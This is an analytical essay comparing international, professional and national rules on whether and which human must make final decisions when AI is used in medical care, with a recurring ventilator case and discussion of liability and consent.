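Neither UNESCO's three formulations nor WHO's guidance specifies which human decides, but WHO gives the patient a larger role. It says that AI systems should assist "medical providers or patients", and that the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans should be part of informed consent. It also says that patients who withhold consent should not lose essential services as a result.

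Under this principle, a patient who can speak can ask her doctors to work out her prognosis without the algorithm and still receive care. The woman on the ventilator cannot ask, and the principle does not specify who consents on her behalf, so her family would need national law on representation to make use of it. Even a competent patient who consents to the use of AI may not control the decision, because her doctor may follow the prognostic system without thinking.

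### Responsibility without a single decider

The guidance's principle on responsibility relies on "human warranty", a French idea included in the revision of the country's bioethics law. Patients, professionals and designers discuss which points in a system's development and use are critical, then set up human supervision at those points. This is meant to keep the algorithm medically effective and open to questioning as it learns. Human warranty is human oversight, not human determination, because the supervision need not involve a decision about any particular patient.

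When harm occurs, the process should identify the relative roles of the manufacturer and the clinical users. WHO adds that institutions have a duty to take responsibility for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how an algorithm reached its result. It also describes a "faultless responsibility model", which holds everyone involved in developing and deploying the system responsible, regardless of what they intended or whether they could have controlled the outcome. This is meant to prevent cases where many people share a problem and none of them takes responsibility for it.

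Under this model, as under strict liability, a victim can get redress even if no doctor made a decision. So the argument from responsibility supports human determination only where moral responsibility is at stake.

### Where principles conflict

WHO states no exception to full control. However, in its introduction to the principles, it accepts that several ethical considerations often apply to one situation and "require weighing up and balancing", through a process that those affected will consider fair. This has a similar effect to UNESCO's paragraph 11 and raises a similar difficulty, because there is no time for such a process during a cardiac arrest.

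WHO's principles are most likely to conflict in places with few doctors. The guidance suggests that AI could carry out screening and evaluation where medical expertise is insufficient. In a rural clinic with a scanner and no radiologist, requiring a qualified person to read every image may leave the images unread. If software sorts the scans and a nurse decides which patients to send to the city, a human is still involved, but the nurse cannot tell whether the software is right. WHO's commitment to equitable access favours using the software here, while its autonomy principle is a reason for caution, and the guidance does not rank the two.

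The WHO guidance also gives governments the option to ban or restrict AI in "unprepared or other inappropriate contexts". WHO's example is a country without adequate data-protection law or regulation. By the same reasoning, a ward with too few doctors to examine a system's outputs is unprepared for it. A regulator could then conclude that the ward should not have the system, instead of accepting cursory review as the best available.

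### Systems that a vendor controls

The human-rights organisation Privacy International reviewed the guidance at WHO's request and published *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* a month after the final text appeared. The organisation praises the guidance as thorough. Most of its criticism is not about the autonomy principle, but part of it is relevant to the phrase "full control of health-care systems".

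The organisation points out that in many public contracts, one company supplies, builds, operates and maintains the AI system, and the public authority lacks the knowledge or the oversight to check it. The authority may lose the ability to modify the software, update it or fix its vulnerabilities, and may find it hard to change supplier. Suppose that in a routine update, the prognostic system's maker lowers the threshold at which it recommends withdrawal. Doctors can still override every recommendation, but nobody in the hospital chose the new threshold or can restore the old one, and most will not know that it changed. A hospital that wants control of the system as well as of individual decisions has to secure that control in its purchasing contract.

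Privacy International draws these concerns from research on surveillance partnerships between states and companies, so they are a warning to hospitals, not evidence of what hospitals do. It also objects that WHO did not challenge the assumption that AI will make health care more efficient, for which there was little evidence at the time, and that ethical guidance cannot replace enforced legislation. The objection about efficiency matters for human control because efficiency is the usual reason for giving up that control. UNESCO's paragraph 36 lets people rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", and a hospital that gives such a reason ought to show that the gain exists.

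### Models that patients use on their own

WHO wrote the 2021 guidance before chatbots based on large models came into general use. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multi-modal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and can produce several kinds of output. WHO reissued that guidance in 2025. It covers five areas of use, and the question of who decides is different in two of them. In diagnosis and clinical care, a clinician stands between the model and the patient, whereas in what WHO calls patient-guided use, the patient investigates symptoms and treatments alone.

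The main addition for clinicians is a warning about automation bias. WHO uses the term slightly more broadly than usual, to cover both overlooking an error that the professional would otherwise have caught and improperly delegating a difficult choice to the model. The second can happen even when the model makes no error, so testing the model for accuracy would not reveal it. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot whether to continue ventilation, receive a balanced and accurate answer, and do what it recommends. She has then let the model settle what the patient's life would be worth to the patient, a question that the patient, the family and the doctor should have settled.

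Patient-guided use presents the opposite problem. If a man with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital and stays at home on its advice, a human has still made the final decision. On its face, this satisfies UNESCO's health paragraph and WHO's wish that AI help patients make informed decisions, but there was no clinician to override the output. WHO's concerns about this kind of use include false or incomplete statements, manipulation, loss of privacy, less contact between patients and clinicians, and health care outside the health system and the rules that govern it.

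A clause that requires "a human" to decide therefore doesn't protect this man, because it was never meant for a case in which the only human lacks the medical knowledge. The measures that might help him are aimed at the model rather than the moment of decision. WHO recommends, for example, that independent third parties audit widely used models after release and publish the results. This is a form of public oversight, which UNESCO's paragraph 35 also recognises.

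### The Seoul declaration of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, and South Korea's health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, issued the AI Healthcare Seoul Declaration at the opening of the World Bio Summit. It was the first joint declaration on the use of AI by the ministry and the head of WHO, according to *AI로 보건위기 조기 탐지…복지부·WHO, AI 헬스케어 서울선언문 채택* (신, 2026). Much of the declaration concerns fair access, research and investment. The Korea Times' *Lee says AI should be used to bridge health care gaps worldwide* (2026) summarises it as a call for global solidarity, shared benefits and safe, responsible use.

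Press accounts differ on what the declaration provides about human decisions. In the strongest account, 이 (2026), a medical journalist writing in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reports that the declaration assigns all final medical judgements, and ethical and legal responsibility, to humans, and adds "medical staff" in brackets. On this account, AI cannot diagnose or treat patients autonomously. If that is right, the declaration is as broad as UNESCO's health paragraph and more specific about who must decide.

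The most detailed account, *보건분야 혁신에 AI 잠재력 확인…결정 과정과 감독은 인간이 담당해야* (조, 2026), is more cautious. It reports that the declaration makes clear that final judgement in medicine lies in a human decision-making process, but it does not include the word "all" or mention medical staff. The Korean phrase is ambiguous. It can mean "humans and their decision-making process" or "a decision-making process between one human and another", and a subheading in the article that refers to communication between humans favours the second. The difference matters to the family of the woman on the ventilator, because a doctor deciding alone would satisfy the first meaning, while the second would require a conversation, presumably with them.

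The same article gives two versions of the rule on oversight. In its summary of the declaration's general commitments, people must use health AI within its validated scope and with mandatory human oversight. In its account of the specific measures, the signatories promote use only where human oversight is possible, a condition that can be met even when no doctor looks at the output. ABC Color's *Corea del Sur y la OMS adoptan una declaración conjunta* (2026), which relies on the ministry's communiqué, instead reports supervision in proportion to the risks, and 신 reports supervision in proportion to both the risks and the system's purpose. These versions are compatible if the declaration combines a sliding scale of oversight with a fixed rule on final judgement, much as the 2021 guidance does. But anyone who wants to rely on the declaration against a hospital should quote the official wording,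 because the press versions would support different complaints.

The accounts diverge most on responsibility. 이 reports that legal responsibility rests with medical staff, while 조 reports a call to protect individual health professionals from liability that stems from defects in the system. Both could be true if the doctor answers for her judgement and the maker for the software, but a defect usually causes harm through the doctor's judgement. If faulty training data make the prognostic system too pessimistic and a doctor, having weighed its forecast carefully, withdraws ventilation, her decision and the defect are both causes of the death. When a reporter at the press briefing raised the concern that responsibility might stay with clinicians and patients, Tedros replied that there was no uniform recommendation yet and that countries still had to reach agreement, as reported by 신 (2026),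 in *[일문일답] 정은경 장관·WHO 사무총장 "AI 선언문 핵심, 형평성…최종 판단은 인간*. So it would be a mistake to cite the declaration as having settled who is liable, despite the headlines about final responsibility.

조's account includes two other provisions that matter when applying the declaration. The limit to a validated scope of use applies no matter who decides. If the makers tested the prognostic system only on patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest, a hospital should not use it for a head injury, however carefully the doctor reviews the result. The declaration also calls for guaranteeing patients' right to be informed about the use of AI and to decide on it, which takes up the 2021 consent requirement.

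### The OECD and the Vatican

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They apply to every sector and have no rule for medicine. The 2019 text asked AI actors to put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision replaced this phrase with "capacity for human agency and oversight", which is broader because it covers monitoring and the correction of misuse, but no longer names a human decision as the thing to preserve. Even the older wording asked only for a capacity, which a hospital has if its doctors could decide, and gave that capacity as an example of a safeguard appropriate to the context. The revised principles also call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A family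 could use the principles to argue that the hospital must be able to stop the prognostic system, but the principles alone would not establish that a doctor had to make the decision about their relative.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, is at the other end of the range. It says that decisions on a patient's treatment, and the responsibility for them, "must always remain with the human person" and should never be delegated to AI. The sentence doesn't weaken "always" by asking states only to pay attention to the matter, and it makes no allowance for limited contexts. The requirement rests on the patient's dignity and the nature of the health professions, so it applies even if the machine is more accurate. Read literally, it is as hard to apply as UNESCO's "always" to an implanted device that must act within seconds.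 The note is also one of the few texts to deal directly with rationing, and it rejects using AI to determine who should receive treatment mainly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency. It objects to the criterion as much as to the use of AI, so the objection would also apply to a committee of doctors using the same metrics.

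## Deciding which human must decide: the medical profession's rules

If a clause leaves the final decision to "a human", several people could make it for the woman on the ventilator. The intensive-care physician is the obvious candidate, but a nurse may be in charge of the ventilator overnight, the hospital may have a committee for such cases, and her daughter may know best what she would have wanted. UNESCO's three formulations and WHO's guidance don't specify which of them must decide, but professional bodies do, and doctors' organisations mostly choose the doctor.

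The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, included a rule on final decisions in its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, which its General Assembly adopted in Porto in October 2025. WMA (2025) replaced a shorter statement, WMA (2019), which had no such rule.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

The 2019 statement hardly needed such a rule, because a footnote limited "health care AI" to systems that "augment, not replace, the work of clinicians". The statement therefore did not cover systems that replaced a doctor. The 2025 statement still uses the language of augmentation but adds rules on who decides.

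| Question | 2019 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say on care? | Not stated | A licensed physician |
| What must happen to an output? | Nothing specific | A physician reviews it before it shapes care |
| Who is liable if the output is wrong? | Developers and those who mandate the system's use | Developers, physicians and health-care organisations, in proportion to their roles |
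| Is there a rule for life-and-death uses? | No | Extra safeguards if nobody can fully explain the system |
| Can the patient refuse AI? | Not stated | Yes, "where feasible" |

This change gave physicians authority but removed some of their protection. In 2019 the WMA held that developers, and anyone who makes a system's use compulsory, should be liable for its malfunctions and inaccurate outputs. It reasoned that developers usually know most about the system's risks and are best placed to reduce them. The 2025 statement has no equivalent sentence about liability.

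### Physician-in-the-loop

Physician-in-the-loop is the WMA's stricter version of the human in the loop. It requires a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs before they shape clinical care". This is much more specific than UNESCO's health paragraph. The physician must actually review the output, so the power to stop it is not enough. The review must also happen before the output affects care, which rules out a human on the loop. The requirement covers every output, whether or not a life depends on it.

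Requiring authority over an output is slightly weaker than requiring a physician to make the decision. A physician who could reject the output "withdraw ventilation" has authority over it even if she never forms her own view. But the statement also describes the physician as "the final decision-maker" and requires physicians to keep exercising professional judgement, so as a whole it calls for human determination by a physician.

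The definition does not specify how long a review should take or what the physician should look at. The statement comes closest when it calls for ways to track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions, which would at least show a hospital how often its physicians depart from the system. How well reviewers catch errors is a separate empirical question.

When a team provides the care, the physician should consult "all relevant licensed professionals" and keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. For the woman on the ventilator, these professionals would include her nurses and probably a physiotherapist, but not her daughter, who has no licence. Physician-in-the-loop ranks the physician above the software and its other users, but not above the patient. The statement gives the physician final responsibility for "diagnosis, indication, and therapy" (an indication is the medical ground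 for a treatment). It also builds on the WMA's Declaration of Lisbon, which affirms the patient's right to self-determination, and does not change the law or ethics of consent. If the daughter has legal authority to refuse further ventilation for her mother, the physician cannot use this rule to continue it.

### Whether the definition fits the preamble

The preamble seems to allow something that the definition forbids. In it, the WMA recognises that in "specific, well-defined tasks" AI "may perform independently but always under human accountability". An insulin pump that uses AI might adjust the dose every few minutes while the patient sleeps. Somebody can be accountable for the pump, but no physician reviews each dose before the patient receives it.

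If we read the independent tasks as only those that do not affect care, such as booking appointments, the preamble would add little, because a separate sentence in the statement already calls for "appropriate human oversight" of administrative uses. Administration is also hard to separate from care, since booking software can put a cancer patient at the back of the queue.

"Independently" might instead mean only that the system produces its output without help. Software that measures a tumour on a scan does a well-defined task by itself, and a radiologist can still review the measurement before anyone acts on it. This reading fits both passages and probably covers much of the AI in radiology. It doesn't fit the pump, because the pump's output is the treatment itself, so nobody can review it before it takes effect.

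The definition requires a review of outputs, and nobody can review a dose that the pump has not yet calculated. A defender of the statement could reply that the physician reviewed the pump's settings when she prescribed it, much as a cardiologist decides in advance when an implanted device should fire. That may be good medicine, but it does not meet the definition.

The scope clause does not solve the problem. The statement is meant to apply to uses "where AI primarily augments human decision-making". If those words limit its scope, they exclude a pump that decides alone, but they also exclude a prognostic system that ends ventilation alone. The rule would then not apply where a system had taken over the decision.

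The two passages therefore conflict over systems whose outputs take effect at once. The drafters seem to have expected some autonomy, since a later paragraph refers to "the degree of autonomy granted to the system" and another to the delegation of tasks to AI, but they did not write an exception into the definition. A hospital that adopts physician-in-the-loop as its policy should write the exception itself, listing the tasks that may run without review and naming someone accountable for each. The preamble requires only "human" accountability, which a manager could provide, but the person named for a treatment should be a physician, because the statement gives physicians final responsibility for therapy.

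The word "all" also causes problems on an ordinary ward. If an early-warning score prompts a nurse to check a patient's blood pressure at night, the output has shaped care before any physician has seen it, and few physicians would want the nurse to wait. In an American Medical Association survey (AMA, 2026), 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, most commonly to summarise research and document care. Reviewing every such output with equal care would create the "unnecessary cognitive load" that the WMA's own statement is meant to protect physicians from. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* sets out a more workable rule, under which a clinician makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, but the depth of review depends on the clinical risk and the model's uncertainty. WHO's sliding scale is similar, and both have the weakness that somebody must grade the risk.

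### Life-and-death uses that nobody can fully explain

The WMA's 2025 statement gives the physician the final say on everything, so it has no separate ban on ceding life-and-death decisions like the one in UNESCO's paragraph 36. It also says that the explainability required of a system should generally be proportional to the clinical risk and the system's autonomy. If full explainability cannot be achieved in "high-stakes contexts such as life-and-death decision-making", the statement requires additional safeguards and oversight.

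This rule treats two tools for the same decision differently. The Amsterdam tool shows a doctor which way each criterion pushed the result. A neural network that predicts survival from thousands of data points gives no comparable explanation, so a hospital that uses it to inform withdrawal of ventilation needs extra safeguards. The condition for these safeguards will nearly always hold for most complex models, because they rarely meet the high standard of "full" explainability.

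The statement does not list the safeguards. A hospital could reasonably require a second physician to assess the patient before seeing the output, a minimum waiting period after a brain injury, or proof that the system works on similar patients. It should probably require some of these for explainable tools too, since a clear display does not correct undue pessimism in the underlying records.

### The patient's right to refuse

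Under the 2025 statement, patients should have the right, "where feasible", to refuse AI-mediated interventions and request "human-only assessment". This lets a patient choose what kind of assessment she gets, but it does not make her the final decision-maker on her diagnosis. She has no matching right to an assessment by an algorithm alone, even if she trusts it more than her doctor.

The words "where feasible" could make the right to refuse AI meaningless. If a hospital builds AI into its scanners, records and monitors, it can truthfully tell a patient that it has no way of assessing her without AI, so the right would be weakest in the hospitals that rely on AI most. Where systemic integration makes refusal impossible, the statement requires that the patient's data remain "anonymous and non-traceable". But privacy does not address a patient's objection to a machine judging her prognosis,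 and it is unclear how a hospital could treat her using data that nobody can trace to her. WHO's guidance protects her better on one point, because under it patients who withhold consent should not lose essential services.

The woman on the ventilator cannot refuse anything herself. For patients with reduced decision-making capacity, the WMA statement calls for "tailored consent or governance procedures" but doesn't specify who should speak for them. It also allows a general "consent for governance" where a full technical understanding is impractical, in which patients trust physicians, institutions and regulators to look after their interests. A hospital could easily stretch this to cover her, but the WMA offers it as a response to technical complexity, and what her family needs to discuss is mostly not technical.

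The WMA's statement also requires that patients be able to dispute AI recommendations they think are wrong and to seek redress, including when a health insurer uses AI to determine care, payment or coverage. UNESCO's health paragraph does not clearly cover the stroke patient whose insurer's software rejected her rehabilitation. The WMA's statement does cover her, but it only gives her a right to challenge the rejection, not a right to have a human make the decision.

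### Any licensed professional

In May 2026, seven months after Porto, the WMA led a statement to the World Health Assembly on behalf of the World Health Professions Alliance (WHPA), which represents 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. The statement, *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards*, gives a wider answer, calling for regulatory frameworks to ensure that "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority". All WHPA member organisations, including the WMA, agreed to the text.

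A hospital that follows the WMA's rule also satisfies the Alliance's, but the reverse is not always true. Under the Alliance's wording, a pharmacist could make the final decision on a software warning about two drugs, and a physiotherapist on a recommendation about a patient's exercises, if their licences cover those decisions. The nurse with the early-warning score could act on it at once. If a country licensed specialist nurses to withdraw life support, the Alliance's wording would let such a nurse decide about the woman on the ventilator, while the WMA's would still require a physician. National licensing rules, including those of medical councils, therefore largely determine who may decide under the Alliance's wording.

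The Alliance's statement, only a few sentences long, does not define "final clinical authority" or require anyone to review each output, so a professional who monitors a system and can intervene might satisfy it. A hospital policy could combine the Alliance's list of people with the WMA's requirement of review before the output affects care.

Even physicians' organisations do not always insist that a physician make the decision. The AMA quotes its chief medical information officer, Margaret Lozovatsky, as saying that clinical decision-making "must still lie with clinicians", a word that ordinarily includes nurses.

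### The American framework: who could have prevented the harm?

The AMA, the largest physicians' group in the United States, has addressed the related question of who is liable when clinical AI harms a patient. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's losses. The AMA argues that protecting patients requires everyone involved to be accountable for their own part, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

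The AMA's framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), released on 13 October, includes a test for dividing responsibility. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises it as four questions: what clinical function the system performs, what evidence shows that it can do so, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. Accountability depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

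Suppose again that a vendor's routine update lowers the threshold at which the prognostic system recommends withdrawal, and a patient who might have recovered dies. The vendor controlled the threshold and knew about the change. The hospital could have required notice of updates and tested this one. The physician had authority over the patient's care but did not know the threshold had changed. Under the AMA's test, most of the accountability falls on the vendor and some on the hospital. The physician's share is small, unless the recommendation plainly conflicted with the patient's condition.

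The October framework, which is not binding, differs more fundamentally from the WMA's statement. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and that authority and oversight can change as the evidence does. A system that performed well enough could presumably gain more freedom to act. Under the WMA's physician-in-the-loop approach, the physician keeps final authority whatever the evidence. The AMA's framework therefore suits someone who wants human decisions mainly because humans catch errors, while the WMA's statement suits someone who thinks a person should decide even when the machine is more accurate. The framework also does not fit easily with policies the AMA's delegates had adopted in June, under which AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker".

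### Do the rules protect patients or territory?

Physicians' organisations wrote most of these rules, and the rules give physicians the last word. Some evidence supports the suspicion that they protect the profession's territory. The WMA's statement recommends the term "augmented intelligence" partly because it "enables more effective advocacy" with policymakers. In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the framework makes physicians responsible for, among other things, defining which tasks must stay with them rather than go to other health-care practitioners. In the AMA's survey, nearly half of physicians strongly opposed patients' using AI to interpret their own radiology or pathology results.

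The objection is more serious if AI does better without the doctor. A viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA, quoted by TechTarget, argues that AI alone is likely to give better care on medicine's cognitive tasks than physicians working with or without it, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills. If so, requiring a physician's review would make care worse while keeping physicians employed. The article's co-authors include the technology investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai Health, so this side of the dispute also has an interest in the outcome.

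The AMA replies that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It says physicians remain responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals, and that patients will rely on them for accountability that technology alone cannot provide. A clinician writing for the consultancy Advisory Board (2026) adds that intuition is a clinical signal, recalling moments in intensive care when the data looked stable and the patient did not. Those memories are weak evidence, since people remember the hunches that proved right. The AMA's point about accountability is stronger because it holds even if the machine is more accurate.

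But this reply does not fully support the WMA's rule. Nurses and pharmacists can also weigh a patient's goals and lose their licences for doing so badly. The reply therefore justifies requiring a human, and probably a licensed one, which is the Alliance's position. Requiring a physician is justified only if the decision needs a physician's training. That is easy to show for withdrawing ventilation after a brain injury, where the prognosis is uncertain and an error is fatal, but much harder for a routine warning about two drugs. The objection is therefore right that the rule should not cover "all AI outputs", but it does not defeat the case for giving physicians the final say on the gravest decisions.

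### Who carries the blame?

Physicians themselves raise the other objection, that they often cannot check what they are responsible for. Under the WMA's 2025 statement, final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis, indication and therapy "must always lie with the physician". *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A triage system may also misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. If being responsible for an error requires some chance of discovering it, the rule makes physicians answer for other people's faults. Physicians may also become less able to discover errors over time, and 88% of those in the AMA's survey were concerned about skill loss.

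An Alabama lawsuit over a death and a screening program for heart abnormalities shows how this can happen. According to the court's opinion, available on Justia, staff at licensed clinics entered test data, the software generated a report, and a physician used his or her medical judgement to draw up a treatment plan. Bettelheim reports that the software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, a term that reads like a safeguard for patients.

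The WMA's statement does address this by calling for "clearly distributed accountability" among developers, organisations, regulators, researchers and clinicians, in the same paragraph that places final responsibility on the physician. A later paragraph on liability requires these parties to share accountability in proportion to what each did in designing, deploying or using the system, so that no one party bears it all by default. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, agree that placing sole liability on physicians is increasingly inappropriate.

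The WMA uses "accountability" both for what always lies with the physician and for what everyone should share. These passages are consistent if "final" means last in order, not the whole. The physician then answers for her own judgement, including whether she used the system within its proper scope and weighed its output against the patient in front of her. The developer answers for the software, and the hospital for choosing and maintaining it. This division is fair, and the liability paragraph supports it, but an opposing lawyer can quote "must always lie with the physician" and leave out the passage on shared accountability.

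The two halves also differ in how soon they take effect. A medical association can tell its members today that they bear final responsibility, whereas sharing legal liability usually takes legislation or court decisions. Becker's Hospital Review cites a WHO Europe survey from November 2025 in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for errors by AI systems. In the other countries, a physician who accepts the WMA's rule already bears the responsibility with no assurance that liability will be shared, so the objection stands on this point.

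The AMA is trying to close that gap in the United States. In November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if a product they mandate causes harm. This is close to the position the WMA dropped in 2025. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect physicians who decline to use a tool or to follow its recommendation. That protection matters for human determination because a physician who expects a lawsuit whenever she departs from the output isn't really free to override it.

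But together these demands revive the suspicion that physicians are protecting their territory, since they would keep the final say while others took on more of the liability for mistakes. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on how far physicians are shielded from liability. If the shield covers only defects that the physician could not have found, it matches liability to control, as the AMA's October test does. If it also covered a physician who approved "withdraw ventilation" without examining the patient, she would have authority without responsibility, which would remove the main argument for giving her the decision.

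A hospital can deal with part of this without waiting for legislation. When it buys a prognostic system, it can insist on a contract that makes the vendor responsible for software defects, rather than accept one that merely leaves final decisions to doctors. It can also require the system to show which test results each forecast used and how old they are, so that the physician can check them before deciding.

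## Finding and comparing national guidance

A national medical council can often take away a doctor's licence, while UNESCO and the World Medical Association cannot. Finding out who must decide about the woman on the ventilator therefore requires the rules of the country where her hospital is. Brazil, China, India, Japan and Taiwan each have an official text on AI in medical care. The texts differ in who wrote them, whom they bind and which measures they include that are meant to keep decisions with people.

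### Where to look

Most national rules on AI in medicine come from one of four kinds of body. A health ministry may write to local officials to explain how an existing statute applies to AI, as Japan's did in 2018. A medical research council may publish an ethics guideline, as India's did. Brazil's rule came from the body that disciplines doctors, and China's came from the authorities that supervise clinics. The kind of body gives some idea of the content, since a research council will probably concentrate on trials and consent, and a disciplinary body on the duties of doctors.

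National guidance may not mention AI in its title. China's main provisions are in *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知*, 41 articles on the supervision of online medical care that the National Health Commission and the authority for traditional Chinese medicine issued on 8 February 2022. Only three of the articles mention AI, so a search for AI guidelines would probably miss the document. Rules on telemedicine, prescribing and the licence to practise are therefore also worth searching.

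Provinces may also have their own rules. Article 39 of the Chinese rules directs provinces to write implementing measures, and the Fujian Provincial Health Commission's *福建省互联网诊疗监管实施办法（试行）* (2024) lists the national rules among its legal bases. In February 2025, Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* reported that health authorities in Hunan had prohibited online providers from generating prescriptions with AI. The story presents the ban as new, but the national rules had contained almost the same prohibition for three years. A reader who relied on the story might wrongly conclude that online doctors elsewhere in China were free to generate prescriptions with AI.

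Local rules can be revoked soon after publication. The regional medical council of Rio Grande do Sul, in southern Brazil, adopted a resolution on AI in March 2025 and published it in the official gazette on 28 May. The national council, the Conselho Federal de Medicina (2025), decided to revoke it on 5 June. The revocation was not retroactive, so the regional rule could in principle still matter for something a doctor did in the meantime.

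### Advice or a binding rule?

Some issuers state whether their text is binding. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare describes its guideline on generative AI in medical institutions, *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引* (29 May 2026), as administrative guidance rather than mandatory rules. Hospitals may adapt it to their circumstances and to the laws that apply to them.

India's text is also advisory. A notice at the front of the Indian Council of Medical Research's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) says only that the guidelines "may be followed", although they use "must" throughout and one clause calls for certain safeguards to be "made compulsory". Verbs are useful for comparing clauses within one instrument, as with UNESCO's "should" and "must", but they don't establish whether the instrument is binding.

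An advisory text can still have practical force. Ethics committees are supposed to use the Indian guidelines when they review research proposals, so a team that ignored them might not get approval for its study. A later rule can also make advice binding. According to the guidelines, India gave earlier research guidelines legal status through its rules on new drugs and clinical trials.

If the issuer doesn't state whether a text is binding, you can usually tell from the legal power behind it, the consequences of a breach, and the date it takes effect. All three show that Brazil's rule is binding. The Conselho Federal de Medicina's *Resolução CFM N° 2.454, de 11 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) cites a 1957 law as the source of the Council's power. Under Article 8, doctors who neglect their duties face professional sanctions, on top of any civil or criminal liability. The resolution took effect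 in late August 2026, 180 days after its publication on 27 February, and it also applies to systems that hospitals already had. A booklet for doctors, Associação Médica Brasileira's *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026), calls it the first Brazilian rule devoted solely to AI in medical practice, although Rio Grande do Sul had a short-lived one before it.

A rule that binds doctors may not bind anyone else. The law firm Machado Meyer, in *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, calls the Council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI systems "questionable". The Council can discipline a doctor who hands a decision to the prognostic system. Whether it can compel the hospital's operator or the software's maker is less clear, since neither holds a medical licence.

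China's rules contain no penalties of their own. Articles 34 to 36 place legal liability on the online hospital or the physical hospital behind it, and refer breaches to the Physicians Law and other legislation. The rules are mandatory even though their title calls them a trial version, because Article 41 put them into effect on the day of issue.

Japan's text is the hardest to classify because it gives a ministry's reading of hard law. *人工知能（AI）を用いた診断、治療等の支援を行うプログラムの利用と医師法第17条の規定との関係について* is a two-page letter, dated 19 December 2018, from the head of a division of the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare to prefectural health departments. It explains how Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners Act applies to software that supports diagnosis and treatment. The ministry's one-page summary of the letter quotes the article, which allows only physicians to practise medicine. A court could in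 principle read the Act differently from the ministry.

More recent Japanese texts are advisory. In *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）* (2026), issued in March, the ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to circulate a general guideline on AI. The government had adopted that guideline in December 2025 under a new AI statute to encourage voluntary action by everyone from developers to ordinary citizens. In April 2026 a Japan Medical Association committee gave the association's president a report on clinical and bioethical questions about AI.

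| Place | Issuer and date | Key wording (translated, except India's) | Status | Change in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Federal Council of Medicine, 11 February 2026 | The decision "will always rest with the physician" | Binds doctors, with sanctions | In force since late August 2026 |
| China | National Health Commission and the authority for traditional medicine, 8 February 2022 | AI software "must not impersonate or replace the physician" | Binding, for online care only | Hunan repeated the ban on AI prescriptions in February 2025 |
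| India | Indian Council of Medical Research, 2023 | "Humans should have complete control" | Advisory | None identified; the Council calls it a "living document" |
| Japan | Health ministry, 19 December 2018 | The physician "bears responsibility for the final judgement" | Official reading of a binding statute | General AI guideline sent to hospitals in March 2026 |
| Taiwan | Health ministry, 29 May 2026 | AI as "an auxiliary tool for clinical decisions and care" | Advisory | New in 2026 |

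These texts take three approaches. Some give the physician final responsibility, some bar the software from doing certain things, and some tie the amount of human oversight to risk. Brazil's resolution combines all three.

### Making the physician finally responsible

Under Article 4 of the Brazilian resolution, a doctor may use AI only as support and remains finally responsible for clinical decisions. Article 18 adds that decisions on diagnosis, prognosis, prescription or any other medical act always belong to the doctor. It binds the doctor directly, unlike UNESCO's health paragraph, which also uses the word "always". Because Article 18 covers prognosis, the doctor treating the woman on the ventilator must judge the patient's chances herself, rather than simply accept the system's estimate and use her own judgement only on the question of withdrawal.

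Article 19 of the resolution lets doctors switch off a system they consider unsuitable, and it forbids penalizing them for departing from the system's output if they keep to technical and ethical standards. The American Medical Association was still asking legislators for similar protection in November 2026. Doctors must also respect a patient's informed refusal of AI, and the article requiring this lacks the World Medical Association's qualification "where feasible".

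Japan's notice requires much less. It says that AI-assisted treatment counts as the physician's own practice of medicine and that she is responsible for the final judgement. It doesn't require her to examine the output, tell the patient about it or record that she used it. A doctor who approves forty outputs in an hour is responsible for all forty, but the notice doesn't tell her to slow down. It relies on doctors taking care over decisions they will have to answer for. Brazil's Article 4 does require the doctor to check the output against the patient's condition and the scientific evidence, and to note the use of AI in the record, but it doesn't specify how thorough the check should be.

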